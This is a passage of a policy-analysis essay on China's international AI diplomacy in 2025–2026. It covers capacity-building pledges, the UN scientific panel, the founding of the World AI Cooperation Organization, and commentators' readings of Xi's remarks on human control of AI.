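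The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which China supported in the 2025 Action Plan, has a broader role than capacity building. It assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The General Assembly approved its 40 members, two of whom are Chinese, in February 2026.

Song Haitao leads an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a UN-linked centre for industrial AI, and has called for more inclusion of developing countries. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and has argued that countries should discuss AI development within a framework of risk. Wang and Concordia's Brian Tse both signed a 2024 declaration on international scientific cooperation on AI.

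Concordia AI described both as "oriented toward AI application, capacity-building, and institutional governance" and thought this might shape how they approached the panel's discussions. The description is fair, though a little harsh on Wang. Two Chinese scientists better known for their concern about frontier risks, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, are not on the panel. But members serve in a personal capacity, so the appointments are weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants from the panel.

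### Does capacity building help safety?

There is a decent argument that capacity building helps AI safety. A country without trained people can't test a model, investigate an incident or tell whether a foreign company's assurances are true. It also has little reason to accept safety rules written by countries that already have the technology, especially if the rules look like a way of keeping it out. Training and access could give it the ability and the motive to take part.

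Concordia AI included both safety and capacity building in its own four proposals for cooperation with China. The first three were joint measures against frontier risks (such as international standards and evaluations), exchanges of ideas on domestic rules, and more funding and academic collaboration for safety research. The fourth was to share AI's benefits widely, for example by including underrepresented languages in new models. Including more languages could also help safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Swahili. China's 2025 standards already require companies to test a generative AI service in several languages if it supports them.

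The opposite worry is that capacity building will dominate the agenda because it is much easier to agree on. Governments like training places, and few will object to a speech about closing the digital divide. When China and the UK held their first official talks on AI in May 2025, the Chinese summary mentioned support for capacity building in developing countries but no specific danger. Concordia AI thought frontier safety might have come up, given British interest in it, but couldn't confirm this.

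Capacity building can also spread risks. At the Group of Friends' second meeting, a Chinese official presented open-source AI as one of China's contributions. Anyone can download and modify such models, which makes them very useful to poorer countries but also means their makers can't take them back. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have argued that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track where they spread. Concordia reported the official's remarks and the scholars' warning in separate issues, without connecting them.

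I don't think the evidence shows that capacity building has displaced safety, because nothing suggests China would have offered the UN more on safety without it.

China's programmes have usually left out safety, even where its own plan allows for it. Each workshop could easily have included an afternoon on model testing.

### From workshops to 5,000 training places

China kept adding offers. In September 2025 it proposed the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which ties the use of AI in economic and social development to the UN's goals for 2030.

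Xi made the biggest promise at WAIC on 17 July 2026, with Guterres in the audience. Xi said China would provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries over five years, the Associated Press journalists Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. He also promised to give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool that gives early warning of dangerous weather, and to cooperate more with regional groups in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Arab world.

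Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, enough to fill about 27 workshops the size of the one in Beijing. That would be a large increase on the three workshops Saleh counted in just over a year. But a "training opportunity" could be a degree or a week of site visits, and the report of Xi's speech doesn't give the training's length, its subjects or the share devoted to safety. Concordia's complaint about sparse details applies here too.

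The two ministry-backed plans from the same conference cover different kinds of capacity building. According to China Daily, the NDRC's plan promises more support for digital and AI capacity building, and the agency published ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad alongside it. The AI ethics plan calls for "governance capacity-building", as CADE reported, which means helping countries to regulate AI as well as use it. If some of the 5,000 trainees learn to regulate AI, capacity building will have started to serve safety, as its defenders hope.

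The UN's next steps were the scientific panel's first annual report and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Less than two weeks later, China also had its own organization, WAICO, after 29 countries signed its founding agreement.

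## What Concordia said about the World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at the opening of WAIC on 26 July 2025, less than a year before the signing. China published very little about it at first. A short announcement in official media put the headquarters "tentatively" in Shanghai and gave three goals, which Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* passed on to its readers:

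- closer cooperation on innovation, so that countries gain more from AI
- wider development, to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't
- better-coordinated governance, so that AI is beneficial

The goals closely match the three suggestions in Li's speech, which Geopolitechs summarized as wider access to AI, joint innovation and joint governance. None of the goals mentions safety. The third could include it, since AI that helps someone build a weapon isn't beneficial, but it could equally cover privacy or fair access to chips. Li told the same audience that humanity should always control AI, but the announcement didn't include this in the organization's responsibilities.

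Concordia AI thought the organization "could become a significant part of China's AI diplomacy" but found too little public information to judge its impact. It took the word "tentatively" to mean that planning was at an early stage and noted that China had given no timeline. The evidence supported this judgment, although planning then went faster than the wording suggested.

Chinese vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu raised the proposal again at the UN on 25 September, saying it could complement the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI. Xi repeated it about five weeks later in South Korea, at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. Concordia AI saw the repetition as a sign of continued commitment but found the organization's timeline, leadership and structure still unclear.

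In South Korea, Xi added that the organization would help countries cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Concordia reported this without comment. Standards matter for safety because they can set out how a company must test a model before release, but nothing in Concordia's account suggests that Xi meant safety standards in particular.

Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that Chinese officials said they were speeding up the organization's founding at a June 2026 press conference on a white paper about global governance. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the organization as a response to a call from the Global South (developing countries) to narrow the digital divide.

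### What the founders signed

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement on China's behalf in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Its members are therefore governments, and it isn't a branch of any existing body. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, but Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, described it as operating outside the UN system.

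The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). That makes 28, and China is presumably the 29th. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* pointed out that no major Western democracy signed. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

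By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying a foreign ministry briefing. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China was taking the lead in ratifying and would work to get the organization physically running. China's own ratification took almost four months. Xi's statement to WAIC in July that WAICO "has come into being" was therefore slightly premature, since countries normally have to ratify a treaty of this kind before it takes effect.

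In its account of the agreement, the ministry mentions safety only once, when it says WAICO should help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Chinese officials had been using this phrase for at least a year. Shanghai's Party secretary used nearly the same words when he met the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton in July 2025, and so did Xi in South Korea. So its appearance in the agreement is only weak evidence that the founders gave WAICO any safety work.

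RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, is slightly more encouraging because it lists promoting safe and ethical AI among the new organization's objectives. But an objective doesn't establish what the organization will do, and the ministry's account doesn't mention a testing laboratory, a duty to report incidents or any power to inspect.

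China put much more about safety into its statement as chair of the whole conference. Four of the fifteen points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* are about it:

- Countries should keep AI under human control and set up systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.
- Frontier AI threatens finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, so leading companies should fit their models with guardrails and deploy them safely.
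- AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide, and people must be able to trace what they did.
- Countries should jointly stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI, and set up crisis management "on a global scale".

This is stronger than the 2025 Action Plan, which left out terrorists and human control. The point about frontier models is also unusually direct for a Chinese diplomatic text because it names both the danger and the companies that should address it.

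WAICO appears only in a separate paragraph after the fifteen points. Its stated aim is to "bridge the AI divide" by helping developing countries build, use and govern AI. The chair didn't give it any of the four safety tasks. Global crisis management would be an obvious job for a new intergovernmental body, as would the mutual recognition of standards, which the chair also wanted. China didn't make anyone responsible for either, and Concordia had criticized the 2025 Action Plan for the same omission.

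### Xi on human control and loss of control

The day after the signing, Xi spoke at WAIC in person for the first time and devoted the second of his four "observations" to risk. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". He then added that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is probably another complaint about American chip controls. Near the end he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control".

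The 2023 Initiative had already mentioned human control, but the reference to loss of control was newer. In DigiChina's collection of short expert comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote that it was Xi's first known mention of this risk for AI specifically. He had raised it at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

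Arcesati doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In an essay published the day before the speech in the Party's top theory journal, human control included preserving people's own judgement and power. People could lose that kind of control by relying too much on a chatbot that works as designed. Arcesati did see some hint of concern about alignment, because Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, and the inherent ones might include flaws in how developers design their models.

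Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more struck by where safety came in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it in passing, and Xi had also given it more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu argues that safety seemed a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, but that a country near the frontier has to address foreign concerns if it wants to lead. The timing fits this explanation well, though it would also fit a government that had changed its language to win foreign customers. Lu left open whether action would follow.

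Other readers were less cautious. The notes to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* called Xi's safety language "strikingly extensive". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) interpreted Xi's words as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI, an American institute, wants an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, so it has an obvious reason to hope this interpretation is right.

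The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), counts slightly against MIRI's reading. The ministry kept the phrase about human control and cut the one about loss of control. It had to cut something, and the full text was public, but officials rarely cut what they think is the main message. The safety framework that TC260 released two months later counts in favor of MIRI's reading, because its warning about self-improving AI is very close to what alignment researchers fear. Whatever Xi meant, at least some of the people who write China's technical standards have this danger in mind.

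Brian Tse spoke to the press about more immediate dangers. In *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*, an article in the Shanghai-based English-language magazine Sixth Tone, he said there was more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, especially the risks from frontier models. He said many experts at the forums feared that misuse was developing faster than society's defences.

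Tse's account is closer to the chair's point about banks and power grids than to Xi's line about loss of control. It is also easier to defend than a theory about what Xi meant, because Tse was describing what specialists discussed in public. The DigiChina contributors concentrated on Xi's wording and paid little attention to those discussions. But Tse was not a detached observer, since Concordia AI used the same conference to launch a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks.

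### A rival order or a development agency

Tse also told Sixth Tone that China was "positioning itself as an architect of multilateral AI governance". Tse described this ambition without judging it, much as Concordia had done with China's capacity-building work a year earlier.

Others were blunter. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) described Xi as presenting Beijing as "an alternative rule-setter" and called this a blow to American leadership. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, saw WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and as a way to get developing countries using Chinese AI technology. An analyst writing for CEIAS, a think tank on Asia, thought the spread of cheap Chinese open-source models might also spread China's governance principles and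 deepen a geopolitical divide.

Chinese officials describe something closer to a development agency. Guo said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, explained that this might appeal to many countries because most have no frontier AI lab, and their leaders have good reason to fear exclusion from an economy built on AI. But Costigan doubted that China would put its promises of equality and diversity ahead of its political preferences. Costigan gave the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data, partly to depend less on Chinese models, an effort Beijing seems unlikely to help.

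So far, WAICO looks more like a development agency, because the official accounts don't give it any power to make binding rules. But the two readings are compatible, since a government that sends its officials to Shanghai for training and builds its public services on Chinese models will probably find Chinese standards convenient too.

The United States isn't offering a competing organization, which gives WAICO more room to recruit members. Brookings described American policy that summer as voluntary and focused on security, with adoption as the first priority.

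Schaefer wanted a broader range of countries to sign before believing that WAICO was gaining real traction. Membership has grown since, but none of the eight countries that signed at the end of July is a rich democracy. WAICO now has 38 members, about half the turnout at the Group of Friends' second meeting. Governments are evidently more willing to attend an informal meeting than to sign a treaty.

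The analyst at CEIAS also makes the most hopeful argument about safety, which is that WAICO could make the spread of Chinese models abroad less dangerous by encouraging stricter testing. Some leading Chinese models are easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. WAICO could encourage this testing without the United States, since many of its members probably use Chinese models and would benefit directly.

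Asia Society was more pessimistic, arguing that Chinese regulators care mainly about controlling content, so proposals on loss of control are unlikely to get far. That may be right, but a focus on content is less of an obstacle to testing against jailbreaks. Regulators who want to stop a model from producing banned political content need to know whether users can trick it, and much the same methods would show whether users can trick it into helping with a cyberattack.

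### Concordia's expectation of 2023

The 2023 Initiative supported talks within the UN on an international AI institution. At the time, Concordia expected China to keep those talks under the UN and push for a strong role for developing countries.

Concordia was right about developing countries, at least in terms of numbers. They make up most of WAICO's known members, and China presents the organization as an answer to their demands. It's unclear how much power they will have. The foreign ministry's account of the agreement doesn't cover voting, funding or leadership, and the headquarters are in Shanghai.

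Concordia expected China to pursue international AI governance on a single track, through the UN, but China now has two. It proposed WAICO at its own conference and founded it outside the UN system, while continuing to support the UN. The chair's statement supports a central UN role, the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and says only that WAICO will "maintain communication" with other international organizations.

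UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This overstated the continuity between the two, since the Initiative had referred to an institution within the UN. In the same speech, Guterres said that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO says it is open to all countries, but most of the UN's 193 members haven't joined.

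Concordia AI could hardly have predicted the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2023, but it had more information by late 2025. It reported Ma's claim that WAICO could complement the UN's work, and said his comments at the UN were consistent with China's preference for the UN to have a central role. It didn't ask why a government with that preference would also want its own organization.

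China probably set up WAICO outside the UN because a new institution would be difficult to build there. At the Security Council meeting where Ma spoke in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' efforts to assert centralized control over AI. China had made its proposal two months earlier, but it could already expect American resistance to a UN institution. In Shanghai it needed only the agreement of countries that wanted to join. That made WAICO quick to set up, but it left out the United States, whose companies build many of the frontier systems that a safety body would most need to cover.
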